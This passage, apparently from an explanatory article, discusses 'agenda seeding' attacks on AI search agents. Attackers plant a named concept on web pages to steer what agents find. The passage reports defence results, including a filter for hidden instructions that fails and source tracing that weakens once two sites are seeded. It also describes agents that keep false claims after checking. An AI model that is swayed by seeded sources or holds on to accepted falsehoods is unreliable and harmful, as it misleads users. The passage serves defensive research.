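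Bi and colleagues' results help explain why warnings work less well than hoped. Their cautious prompt made agents look up more independent evidence, but agents that had already accepted a false claim seldom dropped it after checking. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who spoke to NPR, has had more success asking a chatbot to recheck its evidence after its first answer. This is his experience rather than a controlled result, and the user has to suspect that something is wrong.

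The filter for hidden instructions failed because agenda seeding contains no instructions, as Gemini's false evidence had suggested. Tracing ideas to their source addressed the problem more directly. If only one site had mentioned a named concept, the agent marked any pages it found by searching for that concept as dependent on that site. It was told not to let those pages decide the answer. This lowered the attack's success rate without any loss when there was no attack. But when the attacker mentioned the concept on two sites from the start, the defence only reduced the success rate from 18.8% to 17.5%.

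An assistant could trace labels in the same way. Suppose it finds five pages stating that NRK's report was false, and all five cite the GFCN. It should count them as one verdict, and since the GFCN isn't on the IFCN's list, it should go back to NRK's report and the NewsGuard investigation behind it.
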